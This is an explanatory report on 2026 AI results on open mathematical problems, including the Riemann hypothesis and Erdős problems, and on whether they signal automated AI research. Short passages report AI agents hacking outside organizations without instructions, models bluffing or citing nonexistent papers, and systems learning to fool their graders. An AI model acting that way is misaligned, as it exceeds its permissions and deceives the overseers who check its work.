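# Do AI solutions to open problems show that automated AI research is near?

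## What has AI solved, and why might it bear on automated AI research?

In 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems proved mathematical statements that people had tried to prove for decades, in one case for more than a century and a half. The companies that build these systems also want them to do AI research. OpenAI has announced the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading developers widely expect such automation to have very large consequences. The proofs therefore raise the question of whether a system that can prove a theorem no person could prove will soon be able to do AI research by itself. Developers tie some of their safety measures to this ability, and many forecasts depend on when it arrives.

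An *open problem* is a stated question with no known published answer. Calling a problem open doesn't indicate how hard people have tried to solve it. Generations of mathematicians have tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about where a certain function equals zero. Problem 333 on a public list of questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős was also listed as open until Christmas 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted an AI-generated proof that morning, and that within hours another reader pointed out that Erdős himself had solved the problem in a 1977 paper. An *open-problem result* is a solution, or a substantial partial solution, of an open problem in which an AI system did an essential part.

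Many of these results come with a version in *Lean*, a programming language for writing proofs that a small, trusted program can check step by step. A successful check leaves almost no room for a logical error, but the theorem in the file may still differ from the intended problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out, so someone has to compare the two. Proving a theorem in Lean is an extreme case of a *checkable task*, one whose output a program or a short test can grade easily and reliably. Ordinary written proofs are harder to grade. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research as a test for AI systems, and needed human experts to grade the answers, partly because a question can have several correct proofs.

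*Research autonomy* is the ability to carry research from the choice of a question to a sound conclusion without human direction. *AI R&D automation* (R&D stands for research and development) means that AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems, from ideas and code to experiments and decisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for anything from a program that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that run the whole process. It counts safety research as part of AI R&D, whereas Toner and colleagues count only work that makes systems more capable, including the design of better hardware. AI R&D automation has already begun under either definition. The dispute is about full automation, which would require research autonomy.

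### The results up to 4 December 2026

A result on an open problem has one of three statuses. It is "machine-checked" if a proof checker such as Lean has verified the proof, "accepted" if mathematicians outside the company have vouched for it, and "claimed" if the company has published it but neither has happened yet for the whole result.

| Date (2026) | Result | System | Standing in early December |
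|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Erdős problem 728, on divisibility | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Machine-checked |
| January | Four Erdős problems, from 700 tried | Aletheia (Google DeepMind) | Claimed |
| May | Nine Erdős problems, from 353 tried | AlphaProof Nexus (Google DeepMind) | Claimed; the problems were already in formal logic |
| 20 May | Counterexample to the unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | Accepted |
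| 1 August | Ten results, three of them on Erdős problems | Astra (OpenAI) | Claimed; Lean version reported for at least one |
| By 8 September | Partial result on the Riemann zeta function | Research version of Claude (Anthropic) | Machine-checked |
| September | Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force | OpenAI agents | Claimed |
| 6 October | Full or partial solutions to 372 problems | OpenAI model | Machine-checked in part; three proofs withdrawn |
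| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with an Anthropic mathematician | Machine-checked and accepted |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI models, separately | Machine-checked; no full expert review |
| 24 November | Exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 | Internal OpenAI model | Claimed; Lean covers a narrower version |

Erdős problems dominate the first half of the year because Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, had gathered them on one website, and the companies saw that they could use the list as a benchmark. Many of the early solutions concerned minor questions. In January the Google DeepMind team also found that nine problems on the list had old, forgotten solutions. The unit distance conjecture was more significant. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians generally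 believed his proposed answer. OpenAI's model found a counterexample with tools from algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Quanta Magazine reports that nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation and that no earlier AI proof had come close.

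From August on, outside confirmation is harder to find, probably because specialists needed longer to read the results than the companies needed to publish them. Yuen's reaction in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* is typical. One of OpenAI's August results picked up where his own paper left off. He presumed the proof was correct, since he had heard of a Lean version, and said he would need time to digest it. Anthropic had two of its own mathematicians examine Claude's partial result on the zeta function, and the Lean version of that result passed a standard validation tool.

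The September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, is the hardest to assess. It relates to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The result concerns a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) still called it a proposed solution at the end of that month. The newsletter Understanding AI later described the problem as solved, and reported that two mathematicians with a rival proof, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had announced a stronger result on 20 November.

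OpenAI's release of 6 October was by far the largest. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in it, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave its model, while Understanding AI reports 706 results. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean certificates accompany 42% according to Leech and colleagues, and about a third according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics, but noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

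Independent groups have checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude. The hypothesis says that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2, and the positions of these zeros describe how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean with no written version. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the statement and the proof were both certified by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library of formal mathematics. They had used several independent checkers. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two further tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's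 files matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo then repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalized version, which extends it to a wider family of functions. As of early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. None of this casts doubt on the proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who took part in the verification, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct but do not know what it is.

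Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, which differ only in the signs of their terms (for a 2 × 2 table, *ad* − *bc* against *ad* + *bc*). The determinant has a fast algorithm, but nobody has found one for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an *n* × *n* table in a number of steps polynomial in *n*. According to the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit needs at least exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps for some positive constant *c*, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since a polynomial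 *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), either bound eventually outgrows every polynomial.

Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). But Anthropic's own documentation, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, stated that no human mathematician had checked the proof.

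OpenAI's claim of 24 November is less well supported. The number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly like *n* to some power, and by 2024 people knew only that the best possible power lay between 2 and about 2.371. OpenAI claims that this power is exactly 9/4. A Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), explains that the Lean version covers only circuits without division, while the theorem in the paper allows division, and that nobody had announced an independent review.

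Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, now presumes that any proof from either company is correct until he hears otherwise. That seems reasonable where a Lean file exists, and perhaps slightly generous elsewhere, given the October withdrawals. It hardly matters for the question about AI research, because the unit distance conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis remain even if we exclude every result that is merely claimed. Those two are enough to establish that AI systems can do an essential part of solving problems on which very good mathematicians had spent decades.

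### Which parts of research a solved problem tests

Abouzaid and colleagues divide mathematical research into three components: creating and selecting questions, developing theories for approaching them (including new definitions and frameworks), and finding answers and proving them correct. *First Proof* tested only the third, which they call the most well-specified and measurable stage. They think most of the important work in modern mathematics lies in the other two. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, a Millennium problem that Grigori Perelman solved without AI. Before Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a dynamics that explains how such objects change.

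Whoever poses an open problem has already chosen the question, as Riemann, Erdős and Valiant did, so a system that solves one gives no direct evidence that it could choose an equally good question. Claude's partial result on the zeta function comes closest to an exception. Anthropic's staff had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed but produced a different theorem as a by-product. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Axios' *AI is changing math* that this showed AI can do interesting research beyond the specific problems people give it. He may be right, although the theorem was close to the question Anthropic's staff had asked.

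Theory is harder to judge, because a proof can contain new theory that nobody has recognised yet. Many researchers had assumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require new theory. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had already toyed with, but that the November proof seems at first glance to use completely different ingredients. His Oxford colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say whether this was a conceptual breakthrough or an enormous application of existing techniques. Root.cz is more confident about the late November results in computer science. Several of them share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and Root.cz infers that AI is now building general mathematical tools, but this is a guess until specialists have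 read the proofs.

AI research has no agreed list of stages, but Chan et al. and Toner et al. describe much the same sequence. A researcher has an idea, designs an experiment to test it, writes the code, runs the experiment and interprets the results. Someone also has to decide which experiments get computing power. Toner et al. assign that decision to research scientists, along with forming and prioritizing hypotheses, and assign most of the coding and monitoring to research engineers. An open-problem result leaves much of this sequence untested, as a comparison with the mathematical stages shows.

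| Stage of AI research | What the work involves | Nearest stage in mathematics | Does an open-problem result test it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Forming hypotheses and ranking them | Choosing questions; building theory | Only the ideas needed inside a proof |
| Experiment design | Finding a test that would separate the hypotheses | None | No |
| Code | Writing and debugging programs, preparing data | Writing a proof in Lean | In part, where the system wrote the Lean version |
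| Run | Spreading work over many machines, watching for failures | None | No |
| Interpretation | Explaining results, including unexpected ones | Checking an answer | Hardly; a proof checker can settle correctness |
| Allocation of computing power | Deciding which projects deserve scarce machines | Choosing questions | No |

AI research most resembles solving open problems when someone has already turned a piece of it into a well-posed problem with a measurable target. For example, Toner and colleagues list finding efficiency gains among the engineers' tasks, and making a given program run faster without changing its output looks much like an open problem. There is much dispute over how much of AI research takes this form, and over whether skill at proofs helps with the rest.

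### Why automated AI research counts as a risk

AI R&D automation worries people mainly because of speed. If AI systems improve the software used to build their successors, and those successors do the same, capabilities could grow faster than the safeguards and institutions that have to deal with them. Chan and colleagues observe that people already take years to understand a new technology and work out a response, and that these human processes may not speed up when AI research does. Safety research could also fall behind, because progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capabilities, especially if systems hide their misbehaviour. Toner and colleagues add that a company with fewer people involved in the research and less time for review would find it harder to notice that something had gone wrong, and that competition would push it to automate anyway. In the most extreme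 scenario, the acceleration compounds inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside it. Shortages of computing power could slow all this down. The experts at the July 2025 workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* differed widely on how likely the extreme scenario is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation now. Toner and colleagues also warn that new evidence may not settle the disagreement, because the opposing views start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

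## What are the main readings of these results?

Few people still dispute the Riemann proof, and the debate is now about what it implies for work outside mathematics, including AI research. Four days after the announcement, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* described two possibilities. The proof may be a sign that AI is close to superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond that of any human. Or the kind of intelligence it took may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that AI models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Others expect both in turn. They think AI will succeed first in mathematics, because machines can easily check it, and in harder fields some years later.

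### The results as a warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known people to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, responded on social media shortly after the announcement. His argument is short:

1. Over three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the mathematical result that would signal dangerously advanced AI.
2. The methods that produced the proof should make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test.
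3. Making AI better at making AI is something people can test.
4. So the same methods may make AI very good at AI research, and nobody can predict how soon.

The inference depends on steps 2 and 3, and step 1 answers one objection to it. When a company announces that its model has solved some Erdős problems, a sceptic can reply that the company tried a long list and reported whichever ones happened to be easy for AI. That reply doesn't work for a problem that people picked out beforehand. Yudkowsky himself had used the example of the Riemann hypothesis in December 2024, when he asked readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved it. He told them they might as well feel that way already, since the news would come sooner or later.

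*Understanding AI* traces part of the Riemann hypothesis's symbolic status to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI agent is asked to prove the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. The scenario made the problem famous among people who worry about AI, but it is about a badly chosen goal and has no bearing on whether a system that can prove the hypothesis would be good at anything else.

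Yudkowsky is more worried about the method behind the proof than about the proof itself. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched, so the company could truthfully say that its product wasn't immediately deadly, but the same process can also enrich uranium to 90%.

He didn't explain how one would test whether an AI has become better at making AI. Presumably he had in mind experiments that AI companies already run, such as training a small model with a proposed change and measuring whether it does better than one without it. Understanding AI suggests that solving the Riemann hypothesis looks similar to the mathematical optimization used to make AI models more capable. It adds that nobody knows for sure whether the breakthrough will speed up AI progress.

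Scott Aaronson is similarly alarmed but makes no claim about methods. His *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), which appeared in September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement and two months before the Riemann proof, recalls what sceptics like himself used to say around 2006. They thought it wildly implausible that a self-improving superintelligence would emerge without warning from some hacker's basement. First, they said, AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites. Then AI would start to solve major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems, and that would be the time to panic. Aaronson thinks even his most conservative colleagues in computer science would have agreed at the time.

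Both signs have since appeared. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* noted at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their agents had hacked outside organizations without explicit instructions. Aaronson is exasperated that many sceptics respond to each sign by naming a new test, usually one AI will pass next year, while insisting that nobody ever doubted it would pass the old one. As a check against this habit, he suggests imagining the news of the past few weeks sent back twenty years and asking whether you would have called it the beginning of a singularity, a period in which AI transforms the world at runaway speed. His own answer is yes, and he thinks honesty obliges him to stand by it.

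This argument is that people who once said a solved Millennium Problem would change their minds should, to be consistent, have changed them by now. It doesn't show how a system that can solve such a problem would go on to automate AI research. Aaronson would probably regard that as a strength, since he says people no longer have to believe in arguments and extrapolations, only in the front-page news.

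Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, responded to these results by deciding to work on AI safety. On 23 July 2026 he received a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and announced at the press conference that he was joining OpenAI to do so. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that in September Tsimerman instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. The institute started with $10 million from the funder Coefficient Giving and is hiring dozens of mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists to develop a theoretical basis for AI safety. Tsimerman says it will collaborate with OpenAI and other developers.

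Tsimerman long doubted that AI would become this powerful. According to Znews' *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân*, he changed his mind in 2022, when he tried ChatGPT and wondered why a system that could talk about chocolate and write poems shouldn't also be able to write equations. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem in May surprised him because he had once worked on the problem himself and failed. By July he was confident that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do, as he told Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. When the interviewer raised the idea that AI might never be good at building theories, Tsimerman replied that people had first said that AI could speak but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest problems but would never do research.

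Tsimerman's decision to work on safety also rests on two more premises, that safety incidents are already happening and that current methods of control are weak. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports both from an interview he gave to New Scientist. As he describes the usual practice, developers ask a model to behave, check whether it does, and more or less leave it at that if it behaves for long enough. He wants test environments in which a model cannot take certain actions until some other condition holds, although he concedes that this is much easier to say than to do. He also wants government and international bodies to examine every model before its release. His argument holds even if AI research is not automated soon, as long as AI becomes more capable faster than people learn to control it.

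Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, another of the 2026 Fields medallists, is optimistic about the same progress. At the July press conference, as Understanding AI reports, he said he expected mathematicians to supply the new theories and frameworks while AI handles some of the technical details, and to redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI gets stronger. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made much the same prediction in a 2014 book, writing that if machines took over work that counted as research, people would reclassify it as computation. Deng and Ellenberg are describing how a profession keeps finding work to do, and changing the definition for that purpose is harmless. Aaronson's complaint applies only when somebody treats the new definition as evidence that AI has not come very far.

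### Search and checking in a field that suits machines

In *But Dumbo could already fly?* (2026), the writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel granted that the unit distance result met what had been his highest bar for AI. It was verifiably true and far from trivial, people had tried and failed to find it, and OpenAI's model had reportedly not been built for the purpose. But he objected to people inferring from it that OpenAI's newest model had become powerful enough to begin automating mathematics.

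That inference is about a trend, and Hoel pointed out that establishing one requires a control, which here means showing that earlier models could not have solved the same problem. Without that, OpenAI might have searched through the open Erdős problems until it got a hit, or this problem might have been unusually easy for AI. People may also have become better at *elicitation*, which means getting a model to use abilities it already has, through better prompts or supporting software. Hoel's suspicion grew when a mathematician got a publicly available model to reproduce the result with a few hints, including that somebody had already disproved the conjecture. Hoel's title compares such hints to the magic feather that Dumbo, the elephant in the Disney film, believes he needs to fly. Hoel suggested that OpenAI had perhaps spent a billion dollars on a model that could solve the problem without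 them.

Hoel then sketched several futures that would fit the evidence. AI might automate all intellectual work. It might get stuck at a passable imitation of expert work in every field, as he thinks it has in writing. Or it might automate some fields entirely and leave others largely unchanged, depending on whether a machine can verify the answers or search for them. He did not rule out fast automation, or even a rapid spiral of self-improvement, but he denied that one result had settled the question.

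Part of this essay is out of date. Hoel asked why AI models weren't solving many more mathematical problems if they fell only slightly short, and by October they were solving many more. He hasn't offered a new argument since the Riemann proof. *On the day the Riemann hypothesis fell to AI* (Hoel, 2026) describes a walk with his five-year-old son and his decision to skip the boy's daily mathematics lesson, so it would be wrong to present the earlier essay as his current position. The earlier essay's demand for a control is still valid and applies to any later result.

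Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the claims people make for language models, has given the fullest sceptical response to the Riemann proof itself. Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result genuinely amazing but argued that little can be inferred from it about other fields. He first points out that Alpöge is an exceptionally talented mathematician who also knows AI well, and that he guided the work for months. As far as Marcus can tell, current AI could not have done it alone.

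His next premise is that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and its library mathlib, which contains over two million lines of formalized mathematics written by hundreds or perhaps thousands of people over several years. Medicine has nothing like mathlib, and mathlib itself is presumably of little use in biology, business or robotics. More generally, proofs can be formally verified, which is difficult to achieve in most other kinds of work. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more with mathematics than with anything else.

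Marcus concludes from this that it isn't at all obvious that Alpöge's approach will generalize. The episode reminds him of 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Many people wrote that the win would change the world, but he thinks Deep Blue was brute force applied to a special purpose and that not much followed from it.

Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long and had not yet produced any new techniques or concepts that he knew of. The page count came from Alpöge's own announcement, and the day after Marcus's essay appeared, Alpöge admitted that the figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. The correction does not affect Marcus's main argument, which depends on the guidance, the tools and the ease of checking.

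More importantly, Marcus was explaining why the proof hadn't rescued a falling stock market, not writing about AI research. He quotes with approval a remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract. His examples of fields that lack good verification are medicine, biology, business and robotics. He doesn't include AI research, much of which consists of writing programs and measuring how well they work. One could therefore accept everything Marcus says about mathematics and medicine and still share Yudkowsky's worry, if AI research turned out to be closer to mathematics.

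Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, an opinion article published after the Riemann announcement, argues that the limit is instead mathematical judgment, the ability to tell a correct but boring result from one that changes how people think about a whole area. AI can now produce mathematics in bulk, but someone still has to make that distinction, and the article expects this ability to become the scarcer resource. It resembles *research taste*, skill at judging in advance which questions, ideas or experiments will pay off, although the article is mostly about judging existing results. If AI lacks this kind of judgment, solving more problems chosen by other people won't make it an independent researcher.

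### Mathematics first, other work after a lag

Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, thinks it plausible that for several years around 2030 AI will be vastly superhuman at mathematics and still worse than people at most white-collar jobs (*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, 2025). He wrote this after AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad but before any of the results discussed here. He counts a system as vastly superhuman if, given any problem for which a human mathematician could have found an informal proof or disproof in ten years, it returns a formal one within a couple of hours or so.

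Hilton's first argument for fast progress in mathematics is that results can be checked automatically. Researchers have needed relatively little effort to build superhuman AI wherever success is easy to check this way, as in board games and video games. Mathematics allows such checks because formal proofs are either valid or invalid and problems can have a unique correct answer. AI went from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad gold in about four years, and Hilton attributes much of that progress to training on mathematics that a program could grade.

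Developers can't get AI systems beyond human level just by training them on problems and solutions that people have written. Hilton thinks they also need two other things. The first is a way to generate new problems automatically. These problems must be varied enough to cover the mathematics people care about, and their difficulty must rise gradually enough for a system to learn step by step. The second is reliable translation from ordinary mathematical language into formal language, because without it a system may learn to fool the person or program grading it. He thinks both are achievable without enormous expense.

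Most other work lacks the quick, inexpensive feedback available in mathematics. Hilton's example is managing a small business, where AI had made unimpressive progress compared with mathematics. AI will still make some progress on such work, because general training and practice on verifiable tasks partly carry over. Where that isn't enough and the task is valuable, companies will eventually pay for real-world feedback, which is slow and expensive to collect. A proof checker responds almost at once, but it may take months to learn whether a business decision was good. Building the infrastructure to gather such feedback on a large scale could take several years, which is why Hilton estimates a lag of two to five years or more.

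Hilton supports it with a rough calculation from revenue. In 2025, the revenue of AI companies was about 0.01% of world economic output. OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow tenfold in four years. If the whole industry's revenue grew tenfold in four years and tenfold again in the next four, it would reach 0.01% × 10 × 10 = 1% of world output by 2033. Hilton acknowledges that AI companies won't capture all the value they create, but he considers this a very bullish forecast by ordinary standards, and it still leaves most of the economy unautomated.

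Hilton's estimate is for the lag between superhuman mathematics and *broad automation*, which means AI doing a large share of the work in the whole economy, so it does not directly apply to AI research. He deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research and thereby everything else. He calls that possibility very salient and says his scenario is probably a poor forecast, all things considered. It is also unclear whether the lag has started, since Alpöge and Claude needed months for the Riemann proof, far longer than a couple of hours per problem.

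Commenters on Hilton's post discussed the question he left out. One expected that AI with cheap, fast and superhuman performance on everything that is easy to check would speed up AI research substantially. Fully automating research engineering alone might triple the speed of AI progress, although this would also require skill at some tasks outside formal domains. The commenter still agreed with Hilton that superhuman mathematics could come years before broad automation, and agreed more strongly with a modified version in which AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics but can't yet *fully* automate AI research. On this view, AI could greatly speed up AI research before it can fully automate it.

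Hilton expected superhuman mathematics to depend on formal proofs. A commenter replied that developers might instead train AI to check informal proofs reliably, which is roughly how human mathematicians work. If that succeeded, the same approach might also work for software engineering and other tasks that are fairly easy to check but impossible to formalize, some of which matter for AI research. Hilton agreed that AI progress on software tasks with easily checked results would probably keep pace with progress in mathematics. He expected progress on fuzzier tasks to lag, and said that AI research might be different.

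### Where the readings part

Yudkowsky, Marcus and Hilton agree on more than their conclusions suggest. All of them connect AI's success in mathematics with the fact that mathematical answers are easy to test. They differ, or would have to differ, over the following questions of fact:

- How did the systems find the solutions? Yudkowsky assumes a method that works on anything testable. Marcus thinks the Riemann proof depended on tools that exist only for mathematics.
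- How many problems did the systems try and fail to solve, and could earlier models have solved the same ones? Hoel's doubts about the unit distance result turn on this.
- How much did people contribute? If Marcus is right that Claude could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can do research on its own.
- How much of AI research can a program or a short experiment test? Yudkowsky needs the answer to be "a lot". Marcus doesn't discuss it, and Hilton sets it aside.
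- Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to check, such as choosing a research question? Hilton expects some of it to, but not enough to remove the lag. Tsimerman expects supposed limits of this kind to keep falling.
- Has AI research already sped up? A large acceleration would undermine any forecast that leaves out feedback from AI research, as Hilton's does.

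## How did the systems find the solutions?

AI systems have solved open problems in several quite different ways, so Yudkowsky and Marcus may each be right about some of them. The methods differ mainly in how a system finds out that an attempt has failed. A program may score the attempt, a proof checker may return an error message, the same model may criticize the attempt in a second pass, or the system may have only its own reasoning to rely on.

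### Evolving programs toward a score

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for a program that produces a good answer rather than for the answer itself. The paper's main example is the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points with *n* coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Three points lie on a line if their sum is a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. The point (2,2) can't be added because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3).

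The problem is to find the largest cap set in each dimension. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions, and in eight there are far too many possible collections to try them all. FunSearch approached the problem as follows:

1. The researchers wrote a program that builds a cap set one point at a time, always adding the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. They left the rule for assigning priorities trivial, so that at first every point had the same one.
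2. They wrote a second program that scores any priority rule by the size of the cap set it produces.
3. FunSearch picks two of the better rules found so far, puts them into a prompt in order of their scores, and has a language model write a new one.
4. It runs the new rule. If the rule fails or takes too long, FunSearch discards it, and otherwise stores it with its score.
5. FunSearch repeats steps 3 and 4, for a total of about a million new rules.

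FunSearch keeps several separate populations of rules so that the whole search doesn't get stuck on variations of one mediocre idea. Every four hours, it deletes all the rules in the worse half of the populations and restarts each of those populations with a good rule from one of the surviving ones.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, although only four of 140 experiments reached that size. Because the result was a short program, the researchers could read it and work out an explicit description of the set. On a related problem, they noticed that the best program treated certain coordinates symmetrically, so they restricted the search to symmetric solutions and found much better ones.

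Most of the guidance came from the scoring program. The language model had no special training on these problems, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe it used little of the context they gave it. They describe it as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. The results didn't depend much on which model they used.

AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, uses the same kind of loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model mutates the better programs in a population and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions, so some of their understanding of the problem ended up in the evaluator.

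This method needs a fast scorer that gives slightly better attempts slightly higher scores. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving because it is unclear how to score an incomplete proof. This is a severe restriction because a scorer needs an object to check, and according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement. Prominent exceptions include the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists a counterexample that Alpöge found with Claude in July. The counterexample is a single explicit formula, which a proof assistant verified within a day.

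### Writing a proof and checking it

Google DeepMind's Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which no program can reliably check. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia's three components, which are built on the model Gemini Deep Think. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for errors, and a reviser tries to repair them. The cycle continues until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit.

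Feng and colleagues found that a model checking its own work often recognizes a flaw it missed while writing if it sees the final answer separately from the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may encourage the model to guess or bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look well supported.

The verifier also allows Aletheia to report that it couldn't solve a problem. Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises. A little over 82% of those solutions were correct, so the verifier still missed a fair number of errors. Some of Aletheia's errors are in its citations. Without web search, the underlying model often cited papers that don't exist. After it was trained to use search, it mostly cited real papers, but sometimes for theorems they don't contain. Aletheia therefore needs access to published work and experts to read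 the proofs its verifier has approved.

Liu, a Stanford mathematician who helps build similar systems, gives a more recent example. In each of 11 OpenAI manuscripts, a checking system called OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed. Liu picked these cases to show what OSVerify can do, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. But they do suggest that a model's approval of a written proof is much weaker evidence of correctness than a Lean certificate.

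AlphaProof Nexus, also from Google DeepMind, gets its error signal from Lean. The user supplies a theorem in Lean with a placeholder where the proof should be (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). A language model edits the file, Lean tries to compile it, and any error message goes back to the model for the next attempt. If a session ends with gaps in the proof, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next session starts from there. The basic version of the system runs many such loops independently.

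The full version adds AlphaProof, an older system trained to prove statements in Lean, which the model can use to fill gaps. It also adds an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's. Evolutionary search needs graded scores, but a Lean proof is either complete or not, a problem Romera-Paredes and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had a cheaper model compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these comparisons into ratings like those of chess players and uses them, in place of a measured score, to decide which attempts to continue.

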